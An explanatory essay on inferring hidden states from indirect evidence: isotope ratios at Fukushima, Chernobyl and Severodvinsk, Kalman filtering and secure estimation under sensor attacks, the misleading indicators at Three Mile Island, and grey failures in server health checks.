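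The caesium evidence was clearer. Cullen's *Status of the Spent Fuel At Fukushima Dai-ichi* summarises Jäckel's 2015 analysis of TEPCO's measurements from the pools. The ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 is much lower in stored fuel than in fuel from a reactor core. In the Unit 4 pool, the ratio started at the same value as in the Unit 3 pool, where the caesium had come from the reactor core. Jäckel's results support the idea that hydrogen and fine particles leaked from Unit 3 into the Unit 4 building, where the hydrogen exploded and the particles contaminated the pool. The Unit 4 pool also contained only about a thousandth as much caesium as the others. Its ratio later fell slightly below the expected curve, which suggests minor damage to the stored fuel. But the caesium level was still very low before TEPCO removed the fuel, and far more would have entered the water if enough fuel had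 melted to restart a chain reaction.

There was a smaller dispute about the Unit 2 pool. Takahashi and Yoshioka found unusually high ratios of caesium-134 to caesium-136, an isotope with a half-life of 13 days. Either the caesium had come from bundles at the edge of the reactor core, or fuel in the pool was damaged. Jäckel found signs of damage in that pool, equivalent to the loss of about 1% of the caesium in one fuel assembly, but they appeared only about a year after the accident, when the caesium-136 had already decayed. The timing makes the edge of the core the more likely source, although the heavy contamination already in the water could have hidden an earlier leak from the stored fuel.

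### High ratios near Unit 2

Groundwater from a drain near the Unit 2 building had iodine-caesium ratios above the maximum possible if fission had ended on 11 March. Matsui inferred that, unless chemistry had altered the ratio, a significant amount of the material had formed at least 10 to 15 days later. Humid air inside the building also had a ratio above the maximum. On the 99th day after the earthquake it was 0.51, compared with a maximum of 0.12 and an expected value of about 0.004 for fuel that had run for a year.

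Chemistry could explain that air sample only if it had raised the ratio of iodine to caesium by a factor of about 135. That is far more separation than on the Seattle filters, but it is plausible for air above contaminated water, because iodine can escape as a gas while caesium mostly stays dissolved. In soil, caesium tends to bind to clay while iodine moves on with the groundwater. Matsui's formula includes neither effect, and he warned that they might account for some of his results.

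High ratios also appeared in groundwater near Units 1 and 4, and in June near Unit 3. Chemical separation could have happened at all these places, but a restart in Unit 2 would explain them only if groundwater had carried its iodine to the other buildings. The pattern therefore favours chemical separation, but it does not rule out a restart, because Matsui thought the drains probably did exchange water. A prompt test for iodine-133, like the one in Seattle, could have shown which explanation was right.

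### Xenon in a shut-down reactor

In November 2011 TEPCO itself suspected that fission had restarted in Unit 2. A few days earlier it had started a system that drew gas from the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor vessel. A sample taken on 1 November contained xenon-133 (half-life five days) and xenon-135 (half-life nine hours). Any xenon-135 from before the March shutdown had long since decayed, so some atoms had split very recently.

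Early on 2 November, TEPCO injected boric acid, which absorbs neutrons. Its spokesman, Junichi Matsumoto, then told reporters that a brief, isolated criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) could be assumed (Saoshiro, 2011).

Two days later, TEPCO attributed the xenon-135 to curium instead in *Detection of Xe135 at Nuclear Reactor of Unit 2* (2011). Curium is a heavy element that builds up in used fuel, and its atoms occasionally split without being hit by a neutron. This spontaneous fission continues after a reactor shuts down and does not need a chain reaction.

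TEPCO tested the idea with a short forward model. It estimated that the curium in the core produced 3.1 × 10⁷ atoms of xenon-135 per second. Each second, a fraction 2.12 × 10⁻⁵ of the xenon decayed and ventilation removed another 0.13 × 10⁻⁵. The stock is steady when production equals loss:

number of atoms = (3.1 × 10⁷) / (2.12 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.13 × 10⁻⁵) = 1.4 × 10¹².

Multiplying by the decay rate and dividing by the gas volume of 3,000 cubic metres gives 0.0099 becquerels per cubic centimetre. TEPCO repeated the calculation for a one-kilowatt chain reaction, slightly below the power at which such a reactor first becomes critical during a normal start.

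| Xenon-135 in the Unit 2 containment | Becquerels per cubic centimetre |
|---|---|
| Calculated for spontaneous fission of curium | 0.0099 |
| Measured on 2 November | 0.027 |
| Calculated for a one-kilowatt chain reaction | 630 |

The measurement is nearly three times the curium prediction, and Thome (2019) could find no published uncertainty for it. Part of the gap may come from the charcoal filter TEPCO used to collect the xenon. The filter gave a krypton-85 reading 1,566 times too low, so TEPCO multiplied the xenon reading by the same factor. Charcoal usually holds xenon better than krypton, so that correction may have been too large. The model also left out the fission that neutrons from curium cause in the surrounding uranium. Neither problem is nearly large enough to close the gap with 630.

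Matsumoto had not suggested a steady one-kilowatt reaction, though. A brief reaction that ended about six days before the sample could have left the same small amount of xenon. In that case, the xenon would have fallen at least fivefold between the samples taken 22 hours apart on 1 and 2 November, but the charcoal readings rose slightly.

TEPCO also argued that boric acid would have stopped a chain reaction, yet the xenon persisted. This evidence is weaker because the second sample came only about eight hours after the injection, when iodine-135 already in the fuel would still have been decaying into xenon-135. Even if the acid had stopped a chain reaction at once, the xenon would have fallen by only about a fifth, which a measurement of unknown uncertainty might not show. The steady temperatures and pressures prove little either, since one kilowatt is small compared with the heat from radioactive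 decay in the core. The best evidence against a chain reaction is that the xenon was both scarce and steady. To match it, a chain reaction would have had to stay at about 0.04 watts, and an uncontrolled reaction would normally grow or die out.

The false alarm came from a bad criterion. TEPCO had told its regulator in October that an absence of short-lived noble gases would show that the reactors were not critical, according to EX-SKF's *TEPCO to Redefine Its Idea of "Criticality"* (2011), which translates a Japanese newspaper report. But curium also produces these gases through spontaneous fission, and the new gas system was sensitive enough to detect them. At a government press conference, a reporter suggested that TEPCO could have estimated the xenon from spontaneous fission in advance (transcript, Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2011).

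TEPCO then set the threshold at 1 becquerel of xenon-135 per cubic centimetre, which by its own figures corresponds to a chain reaction of about 1.6 watts. TEPCO's *Nuclide Analysis Results of Radioactive Materials in the Air* (2011) reports no short-lived xenon on 22 November. This was good evidence against criticality, but it could not test the curium explanation because the detection limit that day was 0.11, four times the earlier reading.

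### Fresh xenon at Cherepovets

Witnesses at Chernobyl heard two large explosions a few seconds apart. Chemistry World describes the most widely accepted account, in which the reactor's power surged to more than 100 times its usual level and steam pressure burst the reactor. In this account, the second explosion was hydrogen, which formed when steam reacted with the metal around the fuel. Some researchers think steam caused the second explosion too.

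A rival account began with xenon from Cherepovets, a city about 1,000 kilometres north-north-east of the plant. A metallurgical works there extracted krypton and xenon from the air, and contaminated air reached the region between 28 April and 2 May 1986. *Estimation of explosion energy yield at Chernobyl NPP accident* (Pakhomov and Dubasov, 2008) reports measurements of the extracted xenon by the Khlopin Radium Institute in Leningrad. The activity ratio of xenon-133 to xenon-133m, corrected back to the time of the accident, averaged 22.4 ± 3.4.

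Xenon-133m is the same nucleus as xenon-133 in a higher-energy state, and has a half-life of 2.2 days instead of 5.2. In a reactor that has run steadily for weeks, each form decays as fast as it is produced, so the ratio of their activities equals the ratio of their production rates. In a sudden burst, the two forms are produced in about the same proportions but have no time to accumulate. Because xenon-133m decays faster, the activity ratio of xenon-133 to xenon-133m is then lower than in the reactor by a factor of about 5.2 / 2.2, or 2.4. A mixture of old and fresh xenon has a ratio in between.

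Pakhomov and Dubasov used a computer model of the reactor's power history to calculate how much sudden fission would produce the measured ratio. They got 10⁵ to 10⁶ joules for each watt of the reactor's earlier average power, which equals the energy from about 1 to 12 days of normal running. Applied to the whole core, this would mean an explosion of 70 to 700 kilotons of TNT, which the damage at Chernobyl rules out. They concluded that only 0.01 to 0.1% of the fuel had taken part. Because they chose this fraction to fit the damage, the damage cannot also be used to test it.

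Lars-Erik De Geer, a retired Swedish nuclear physicist, first saw the data at a conference in 2008. He remembered an old Swedish plot in which air from Chernobyl at an altitude of about three kilometres curved round the Gulfs of Riga and Finland and then east towards Cherepovets. He published a new account with Christer Persson and Henning Rodhe in 2017. They argued that nuclear explosions at the bottom of a few fuel channels shot a jet of debris through the roof to a height of 2.5 to 3 kilometres, and that the steam explosion followed 2.7 seconds later.

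Their case rests mainly on xenon measurements and a weather model. The xenon at Cherepovets contained products of very recent fission, whereas the main debris, which drifted towards Scandinavia, contained xenon typical of a core that had been running steadily. In the model, air reached Cherepovets only from a much greater height than the main debris had reached. *New theory rewrites opening moments of Chernobyl disaster*, a summary from the journal's publisher, adds supporting observations. The two-metre-thick plate under the reactor had melted in one part, but elsewhere was fairly intact and had dropped by nearly four metres. Instruments had recorded seismic activity, and a witness saw a blue flash above the reactor.

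The standard account also includes a power surge, which would make fresh xenon too. But 100 times normal power for a few seconds releases only a few hundred joules per watt of normal power, hundreds of times less than Pakhomov and Dubasov's lower estimate. If the measured ratio is right, the surge must have been far stronger in a small part of the core, and gas from that part must have reached Cherepovets without much dilution by ordinary xenon, as it would have in De Geer's jet.

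The ratio measures how much recent fission took place relative to the xenon already there. It cannot show how quickly the fission happened, or whether it came before or after the steam explosion. *Once again about the nature of the explosion of the 4th block* (2010) proposes the reverse sequence, with a steam explosion first and a "quasi-nuclear" one later. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Russian physicist Konstantin Checherov had also argued for a nuclear explosion, but he blamed failed pumps and thought that about 90% of the fuel had left the reactor. The official figure is that 95% remains.

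The supporting observations also fit other accounts. Molten fuel, mixed with metal and concrete, spread through the rooms below the reactor and could have melted part of the plate after the explosions. Air glows blue when intense radiation ionises it, so an open core could have produced the flash. The weather model is stronger evidence, but it concerns the height of the release, not what drove the gas upwards.

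Lars Högberg, a former head of the Swedish nuclear regulator who took no part in the work, told Chemistry World that De Geer was "in all probability" right. Russian specialists have not adopted the theory. IBRAE's *40 лет чернобыльской аварии* (2026), the Russian national report for the fortieth anniversary, attributes the explosions to an uncontrolled rise in power. It mentions that the literature includes "exotic" versions but does not discuss the xenon. The standard account still prevails, but it has no good explanation for the Cherepovets ratio. Old measurements from elsewhere on the high-altitude route could test De Geer's version, which predicts fresh xenon there too.

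### The explosion near Severodvinsk

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test site near Severodvinsk, in northern Russia, killed seven people. Military officials first described the device as an ordinary liquid-fuelled rocket engine. After reports of higher radiation and of victims in specialised hospitals, the defence ministry and Rosatom, the state nuclear company, said it had contained an atomic battery. Such a battery makes electricity from the heat of a decaying isotope, without a chain reaction. American officials believed the device was the Burevestnik, a cruise missile that independent experts think has a small reactor.

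Four Russian stations in the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which looks for signs of nuclear tests, stopped sending data after the accident. Meduza's *New Russian government data on August 8 explosion* (2019) reports that the organisation's leaders indicated the stations could have recorded the released isotopes. Those data would have distinguished a reactor from a battery.

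On 26 August Russia's weather service, Roshydromet, reported finding strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140 in the air. Barium-139 has a half-life of about an hour and a half, and strontium-91 about nine hours. Nils Bøhmer, a Norwegian nuclear safety expert, told The Moscow Times that none of the four isotopes would have appeared if the device had been an isotope battery. They are therefore far more likely to appear if there was a chain reaction than if there wasn't.

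The type of chain reaction is less certain. Meduza points out that the same strontium, barium-140 and lanthanum turned up on the clothes and in the hair of victims at Tokaimura, Japan, where workers accidentally started a chain reaction in a uranium solution in 1999, with no reactor involved. The isotopes from Severodvinsk are therefore consistent with a nuclear-powered missile but don't prove that there was one.

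Meduza also infers that the reactor stayed intact. The four isotopes can form from krypton and xenon gases that escape easily and decay within seconds or minutes, while the fuel and less volatile products stay behind. Roshydromet's list contains no caesium-137, so on this reading the caesium that doctors found in the muscle of a medic who had treated the victims came from another source.

That inference depends on the list being complete. Greenpeace's Russian branch objected that Roshydromet had given no concentrations and had left out many isotopes that such accidents usually release. The listed isotopes are credible because a government agency published them even though they contradicted the government's story. The absence of other isotopes from the list is much weaker evidence, since an agency under pressure could have left them out. The absence of iodine-133 in Seattle was better evidence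 because the scientists there gave their detection limit.

### Plots of several xenon ratios

The CTBTO's stations monitor four radioactive forms of xenon, because xenon gas can escape from an underground explosion. Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release these forms. Analysts plot the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 against the ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-131m (half-life 12 days). In both ratios, the shorter-lived form is the numerator.

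An explosion makes all its fission products at once, while a power reactor accumulates the longer-lived ones for weeks. By the same rule as at Cherepovets, a sudden burst therefore raises the ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-131m by a factor of at least 12 / 2.2, or about five. Explosions lie towards the right of the plot and reactors towards the left, with a sloping line between them. A single ratio would be ambiguous, because it falls as the gas ages and an old sample from an explosion can match a fresh one from a reactor. With two ratios, ageing moves a sample across the plot in a known direction, so analysts can allow for it.

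Measured xenon emissions from medical isotope plants always fell on the non-explosion side of the line, although simulations had led researchers to expect them on the explosion side. These plants irradiate uranium briefly and dissolve it soon afterwards, so their xenon is young and should be hard to tell from an explosion's. In *New insights into isotopic activity ratios of discharges from nuclear facilities*, Kalinowski, Auer and colleagues (2025) tested five explanations for the mismatch against data from two plants. Adding xenon from stored iodine, or gas left over from successive batches, moved the simulated ratios toward the measured ones, but not far enough. Only mixing old gas with a fresh release reproduced the full spread of the measurements.

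The simulations had been wrong for about 15 years because they assumed each release came from a single batch. Mixing could also shift xenon from a nuclear test towards the reactor side of the plot if old xenon was already in the air. Kalinowski and colleagues also show that missing measurements can distort the plot. When a plant fails to detect an isotope, it may record either zero or the smallest amount its instrument could have detected, and this choice can change the yearly ratio by several orders of magnitude.

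Comparing xenon with another element is a poor way to tell a nuclear test from a reactor. *Considerations of xenon-133 to iodine-131 ratios for discriminating signatures* (Kalinowski and Buhmann, 2017) reports measured ratios ten to a million times higher than the simulated ones, for both American underground tests and European reactors. Soil and filters had held back the iodine, and the ratios from tests and reactors overlapped too much to distinguish the two.

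Even working stations might not have shown exactly what happened near Severodvinsk. Detecting xenon would have disproved the battery explanation, but it might not have distinguished a reactor from a bomb. A reactor that has run for only a few minutes has had little time to accumulate the longer-lived xenon isotopes, so its isotope ratios can fall in the range that indicates an explosion.

### Recurring causes of ambiguity

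Most of these disputes arose from mistaken assumptions about where the isotopes came from and what happened to them afterwards, so more accurate counting would not have settled them. Each kind of mistaken assumption calls for a different check.

| Cause | Examples | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| An omitted source | Curium in Unit 2; leaked gas in the Unit 4 pool | Calculate the contribution of every known source before sampling |
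| Chemical separation | Iodine and caesium near Unit 2; xenon and iodine from nuclear tests | Compare isotopes of one element |
| Transport | The height of the Cherepovets xenon; old and fresh gas from isotope plants | Take samples at several places and times |
| Wrong starting conditions | A reactor that has run for minutes instead of months; a power surge in only part of a core | Use isotopes with different half-lives, together with operating records |

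One check cannot substitute for another. Comparing isotopes of xenon avoids errors caused by different elements separating chemically, but old and fresh xenon can still mix. Repeated samples can show that a source is steady, as they did in Unit 2, but TEPCO also needed a calculation to show that curium could produce the observed amount of xenon.

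## How do operators estimate a quantity after its sensor has failed?

When a sensor fails, the operators of a reactor or an aircraft may need an estimate of the missing quantity within seconds. They still have the other sensors, the readings from before the failure, and a model of how the system changes over time. Control engineers combine these in a calculation called state estimation.

### Which readings determine the state

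Take a train moving at constant speed on a straight track. Its state has two parts, its position p in metres and its speed v in metres per second. After each second,

new p = p + v, and new v = v.

Suppose only the position sensor works, and it reads 2 metres and then, a second later, 3 metres. The operator can infer the speed without a speedometer, because only a train that was at 2 metres and moving at 1 metre per second would give those two readings. If only the speedometer works, it reads 1 metre per second both times wherever the train is, so more readings would not reveal the position.

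A system is observable from a set of sensors if a long enough run of their readings fits only one state. Observability is thus a form of identifiability for systems that change over time. Engineers can check it before anything breaks, because it depends only on the equations of motion and on what each sensor measures. For the train, they write each reading as an equation in the starting values of p and v:

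- position sensor: first reading = p, second reading = p + v
- speedometer: first reading = v, second reading = v

The position sensor gives two different equations, which is enough to solve for two unknowns, but the speedometer gives the same equation twice. Liu (2025) works through the position case with the same numbers in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*.

A driver who knows where the train started can estimate its position by adding up its speed over time. But errors add up too, so a speedometer that reads 0.1 metres per second too high puts the estimate 360 metres too far ahead after an hour.

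### One cycle of a Kalman filter

Sensors are noisy, and trains don't hold an exact speed. The Kalman filter, named after the engineer Rudolf Kalman, handles both problems by repeatedly predicting the train's state, comparing the prediction with sensor readings, and correcting it. It also keeps track of how uncertain its estimate is.

Suppose the filter estimates that the train is at 100 metres and moving at 20 metres per second. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is 12 for the position and 4 for the speed, and the two errors are unrelated.

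The train's predicted position one second later is 120 metres. Uncertainty about the speed adds to uncertainty about the position, so the variance of the prediction is 12 + 4 = 16, a standard deviation of 4 metres.

The position sensor, which has a standard deviation of 3 metres, reads 125 metres. The mismatch is 5 metres. The expected variance of the mismatch is 16 + 9 = 25, so a mismatch of about 5 metres is normal.

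**Correct.** The filter moves its estimate by a fraction of the mismatch, called the gain:

position = 120 + (16 / 25) × 5 = 123.2 metres

speed = 20 + (4 / 25) × 5 = 20.8 metres per second

The 4 in the second line is the part of the position's variance that came from the speed. A train that has gone further than predicted was probably moving faster, so a position reading corrects the speed as well. The standard deviation of the position falls to 2.4 metres, lower than that of either the prediction or the sensor alone.

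If the sensor then stops reporting, the filter keeps predicting without new measurements to correct it. Its estimate remains usable for a while, but the standard deviation grows from 2.4 to about 19 metres in ten seconds.

The comparison step also exposes faults. If the sensor had read 150, the mismatch would have been 30 metres, six times its expected standard deviation. With a healthy sensor, a correct model and normally distributed errors, a mismatch at least that large happens about twice in a billion readings. The filter can discard the reading and keep its prediction of 120, whereas accepting it would have moved the estimate by 19 metres.

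A large mismatch between a predicted and a measured value can mean that either the sensor or the model is wrong. In *Sequential estimation of disturbed aerodynamic flows from sparse measurements*, Mousavi, Jones and Eldredge (2025) simulated a wing hit by gusts at random times. Their model of the airflow could not predict when a gust would arrive, so the first sign of one was a mismatch between the predicted and measured pressures. A filter that discarded every surprising reading would have missed the gusts. Neighbouring sensors can help distinguish a gust from a broken sensor, since a gust usually disturbs several readings and a broken sensor disturbs only its own.

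Slow faults are harder to catch. If the train's position sensor develops an error that grows by 1 metre every second, its readings are exactly those of a train moving 1 metre per second faster. The filter settles on the wrong speed, and its predictions then match the readings. Only another instrument, such as a speedometer, could reveal the drift.

### When some sensors are corrupted

If two position sensors disagree, the operator knows that at least one is wrong but not which. With three, the operator can trust the two that agree if no more than one is faulty.

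Sensors may measure different things, and an attacker may be able to make up to q of them show anything. If nobody knows which ones are corrupted, the state can be recovered only if the system remains observable after any 2q sensors are removed. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012) gives the equivalent condition that any two different states must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

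To guarantee recovery when up to q sensors are corrupted, the operator must be able to determine the state after any 2q sensors are removed, because two different sets of q sensors could be at fault. Suppose states X and Y both fit the readings, X if one set of at most q sensors is corrupted and Y if another set is. The sensors outside both sets are uncorrupted in either case, so their readings must be consistent with both X and Y. If those sensors are always enough to determine the state, X and Y must be the same. Recovery therefore can't be guaranteed once half or more of the sensors are corrupted, because removing 2q would leave none. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, still gives the 2q condition as the standard result.

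Sensor readings can still narrow down a system's state when they can't determine it uniquely. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, consider a system that stays observable after the loss of any q sensors but not after every loss of 2q. Its operator gets a finite list of possible states, one of which is true. If losing q sensors can make the system unobservable, the list can be infinite.

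One of Liu's examples shows such a list. Three sensors on a system like the train measure p, p + v and p + 2v, and two of them are corrupted. The sensors read 4, 3 and 7, then 6, 5 and 9 a second later. Each implies a speed of 2, but they imply initial positions of 4, 1 and 3, respectively. The true initial position is 1, but an operator can't determine that from the readings alone.

Tan and colleagues look for a control action that would be safe for every state on the list, so the operator does not have to pick one. This is difficult because there are many possible sets of corrupted sensors, about 30 million if 10 of 30 are corrupted. Their faster method avoids checking every set, but it can restrict the system more than necessary. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear systems. Its method computes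 a past state from each subset of sensors, runs the model forward to the present, and keeps only the states that agree with the data.

Liu recovered the state in a simulation where four of six sensors were corrupted. Four successive readings from any one sensor were enough to determine all four state variables, so Liu computed a candidate state from each sensor. Two candidates were identical and matched the true state, while the other four all differed.

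The method assumes an exactly known linear model without noise, and that the same sensors stay corrupted throughout. It also assumes that the false candidates do not match one another, which held for Liu because the corrupted sensors had large, unrelated errors. An attacker who knew the model could run a copy of it from a false starting state and feed the results to all four corrupted sensors, producing four matching false candidates against two true ones. Liu considers such an attack very hard, but Tan and colleagues assume an attacker with full knowledge of the system, for whom it would be straightforward.

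Liu's result therefore leaves the limit of one half in place, but shows that a system can tolerate more faults when their errors are independent. The errors in the two channels of Fukushima's water gauge were not independent.

### Experiments with missing sensors

Mousavi and colleagues also simulated the loss of sensors on their wing, which had 11 pressure sensors. They simulated each loss by multiplying the sensor's noise variance by 1,000, which reduces its gain almost to zero. With all the sensors working, the average error in the estimated lift was 0.03. It rose only modestly when they removed the most informative sensor, near the front edge, or that sensor and two others. The filter gave more weight to the neighbouring sensors.

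The estimated map of the swirling air around the wing suffered more than the lift estimate. Even with all 11 sensors, quite different flows could produce indistinguishable pressure readings, particularly when the flows differed in the core of the gust or in the wake. Pressures on the wing's surface determined the lift well, but not the flow farther from the wing. After a sensor fails, an estimator can therefore remain reliable for one quantity but become unreliable for another.

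In *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors*, Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues (2026) simulated outages using real traffic data from three networks of highway detectors in California. A model that combines all the detectors forecasts traffic better than one that treats each detector separately. In the simulation, they switched off half of each network and measured the forecasts only for detectors that were still working.

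| Network | Ordinary model, all working | Ordinary model, half dark | Repaired model, all working | Repaired model, half dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 42.9% | −7.4% | 43.1% | 42.0% |
| PEMS04 | 62.8% | 35.8% | 64.0% | 63.6% |
| PEMS08 | 39.2% | 29.1% | 40.2% | 49.0% |

The figures are reductions in forecast error relative to separate forecasts. On the first network, the ordinary model forecast less accurately than separate forecasts did because it followed the usual practice of replacing an offline detector's reading with its long-run average. The model treated the average as a real measurement, and the error spread to the forecasts for working detectors. The repaired model instead used the working detectors to predict what its internal representation of each offline detector would have been.

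The repair depends on an accurate list of failed detectors. When Shabanpour and colleagues withheld that list from the same trained model, its error rose by 31 to 38%. A detector that keeps transmitting plausible but wrong numbers would not be on the list. In *Fault-tolerant shallow recurrent decoders for sparse sensing with missing sensor measurements*, Pasqual, Tomasetto and colleagues (2026) similarly found, using water and ocean data, that telling the model which readings were missing worked better than filling in values.

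The same kind of inference can find damage that no sensor measures. In *Bayesian thermal digital twin for a space habitat* (Manikkan, Rhee and colleagues, 2026), a team at Purdue University used temperatures in a mock lunar habitat to estimate when and where a simulated meteorite had struck the habitat's simulated protective layer, and how badly. A computer model of the layer and the strike controlled the temperature of real wall panels. Several points inside the habitat had no sensor, so the team estimated their temperatures from heat-flow equations.

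### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the operators of reactor 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, could have inferred from their working instruments that the reactor was losing water. They relied instead on two misleading indicators, and part of the core melted.

Just after 4 a.m., the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The steam generators then removed less heat from the reactor's cooling water, which grew hotter and expanded. The pressure rose, and a relief valve opened on top of the pressuriser, a tank of water and steam that regulates the pressure. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut down automatically. The pressure fell, and the valve should have closed at 13 seconds, but it stuck open and water and steam escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

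According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, a lamp in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, although it seemed to show that the valve had closed. That signal is a good proxy for the valve's position as long as the valve works. Once there is reason to suspect that the valve is stuck, the lamp is no help, because it looks the same whether or not the valve has closed.

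The second misleading indicator was the water level in the pressuriser. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, explains that the reactor vessel had no water-level gauge because one was thought unnecessary. The staff assumed that if there was enough water in the pressuriser, the core was covered too. That is true only while the rest of the system is full of liquid. About five and a half minutes into the accident, water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed water out of the vessel and up into the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water.

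The operators had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because the pressure then becomes hard to control. Two emergency pumps had started automatically after two minutes and were injecting about 3.8 cubic metres of water a minute. Within a few minutes an operator, Edward Frederick, turned one off and cut the other's flow to less than 0.4 cubic metres a minute. Over the first 100 minutes, the system lost about 120 cubic metres of water, more than a third of its capacity. This average loss of 1.2 cubic metres a minute was at least three times what the remaining pump supplied after the cut.

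Other instruments pointed to a leak. The pipe below the relief valve reached 141°C, and an emergency procedure treated 93°C as a sign that the valve was open. But a small leak had often kept the pipe at about 92°C before the accident, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, thought the extra heat came from the valve's brief opening. If he had been right, the pipe would soon have cooled, so a later reading could have tested his explanation. At 4:11 an alarm signalled water in the sump at the bottom of the containment building.

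The pressure and temperature of the cooling water were better evidence, because together they show whether water is boiling. At any given temperature, water boils if the pressure falls below a known value. The pressure was dropping while the temperature held steady, and the operators could have detected the boiling by checking both readings against a standard steam table, whatever the pressuriser level was. They had both readings but did not combine them in this way.

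Shortly after 5 a.m., the large pumps that circulated the cooling water began to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators switched off two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41, which ended the forced flow through the core. At 6:22 they shut a backup valve, which stopped the leak. Accounts differ on who suggested this, and Frederick once testified that they did it because they could think of nothing else to do. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core was out of the water.

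The count from neutron detectors outside the reactor vessel should have fallen steadily after the shutdown, but by 4:20 it was higher than normal, and nobody recognised this as a sign of steam in the core. *Neutronic analysis of the Three Mile Island Unit 2 ex-core detector response*, from Argonne National Laboratory, places the anomaly between about 20 minutes and about 3 hours after the shutdown.

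In *Analysis of the TMI-2 Source Range Detector Response*, Carew, Diamond and Eridon tried to explain why the neutron count swung by factors of 10 to 100. A chain reaction might have been close to restarting, the detectors might have failed, or the water that normally absorbed neutrons on their way to the detectors might have been lost. They built a forward model of the reactor to calculate the detector signal for different losses of water, holding the neutron source constant.

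| Region without water | Detector signal, relative to a full reactor |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Core | 2.8 |
| Outer ring between core and vessel wall | 109 |
| Inner and outer rings | 1,040 |

The outer ring has such a large effect because each centimetre of water absorbs about the same fraction of the neutrons that reach it. Losing d centimetres of water therefore multiplies the signal by roughly e^(0.17d). The outer ring is 27.4 centimetres thick, so losing its water multiplies the signal by about 105, close to the result of the full calculation.

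Carew and colleagues thought a near-restart was unlikely because the core would have had to stay very close to a self-sustaining chain reaction while conditions inside it were changing so much. In a shut-down reactor, the number of neutrons is proportional to 1 / (1 − k), where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. They assumed that k was 0.92. It would have had to reach 0.992 to raise the count tenfold, and 0.9992 to raise it a hundredfold, without going past 1. They also believed that the detectors were working normally.

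The timing of the changes in the count supports loss of water as the explanation. The count jumped when the last circulation pumps stopped at 5:41 and dropped soon afterwards, when the operators injected more water. It dropped again at 6:54, when they briefly restarted a pump, and at about 7:20, when they turned the emergency injection back up. The model was one-dimensional, and Carew and colleagues note that reproducing the whole record would require knowing in detail where the steam was over time.

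Later researchers tried to reconstruct the accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2 (TMI-2). *Determination of the coolant and core status during the TMI-2 accident* reports that losing water from the outer ring mainly lets more neutrons out, while losing it from the core mainly changes how they multiply. A neutron count alone cannot separate the two effects, so researchers also need to know when pumps and valves were operated. Wu, Hsiao and colleagues (1989) used the detector record to estimate the water level in the core and where the core material had ended up. They started from the reactor's known final condition, so that condition cannot be used to test their estimates.

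The operators in 1979 had no such calculations, but they did not need to know which explanation was right. The emergency water contained neutron-absorbing boron, so injecting more of it would have been the right response to either a leak or a near-restart.

### Computers that pass their own health checks

An online service can have the same problem as the lamp. It usually runs on many servers, and a program called a load balancer divides users' requests among them. Every few seconds the load balancer sends each server a small test request, called a health check, and stops using any server that does not answer correctly. A basic health check shows only that the server's program is running and can reply. A server that has lost its database connection can therefore pass every check while every user's request to it fails, which engineers call a grey failure.

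A more thorough check might include a real database query, but then a brief database slowdown can make all the servers fail their checks at once, and the load balancer may take the whole service offline. Operators therefore also measure the service from outside, by sending test requests along the same route as users' requests and recording the delay and error rate.

Delay can mislead operators who look at it alone. Suppose ten servers each take 200 milliseconds to answer, and one breaks and starts rejecting requests within 2 milliseconds. Many load balancers try to keep the number of unfinished requests equal across servers. The broken server finishes its requests 100 times as fast, so it receives 100 times as many as each healthy one, or about 92% of the total. The average delay falls from 200 to about 18 milliseconds, which looks like an improvement even though about 92% of requests fail.

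Power draw is a useful third sign because a meter on the electricity supply does not depend on the server's software. It keeps working if the server's monitoring program crashes or an intruder tampers with it. (Power use can also be evidence that a data centre is training an AI model.) Each common failure tends to produce a different combination of signs:

| Condition of a server at a busy time | Basic health check | Errors seen by users | Delay | Power draw |
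|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | Passes | Few | Normal | High |
| Cut off from its database | Passes | Many | Very short, or up to the time limit | Low |
| Stuck in an endless loop | May pass | Many | Up to the time limit | High |
| Receiving no requests | Passes | None from this server | No data | Low |

No single column is enough to identify the condition. Power draw can be high because the system is doing useful work or because it is stuck in an endless loop, and there may be no errors because no requests are arriving. An intruder could also run pointless calculations to keep the power draw normal, but would find it harder to fake the results of test requests sent from outside.

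## How is a proxy validated when the true value cannot be seen?

An engineer can check a server by sending it a request and seeing whether the right answer comes back. Researchers cannot directly measure the temperature of the ocean 70,000 years ago, and Russia keeps the total output of its plutonium reactors secret. Researchers who estimate such quantities from proxies need other reasons to trust the result.

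Researchers normally work in two stages. In calibration, they fit the relation between the proxy and the state on cases where they know both. In validation, they test that relation on cases they did not use to fit it. Both stages need ground truth, which is a trusted value of the state, so a proxy is easiest to judge if somebody has tried it on a system with good records.

### Plutonium and the impurities in graphite

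Many plutonium reactors contain blocks of graphite, which slows neutrons as groundwater did at Oklo. Uranium-238 in the fuel captures some of the neutrons and turns into plutonium. Operators replace the fuel regularly, but the graphite stays in place for the reactor's life. The graphite's fluence, the total number of neutrons that have crossed each square centimetre, therefore rises with the total plutonium the reactor has made.

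Graphite contains trace impurities whose isotope ratios change predictably when neutrons strike them. The graphite isotope ratio method estimates the neutron fluence from these changes. *Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Development Report* (Reid, Morgan and colleagues, 1999) explains why the method uses ratios. The amount of an impurity varies even within one piece of graphite, so the initial amount is unknown, but its isotopes start in their natural ratio.

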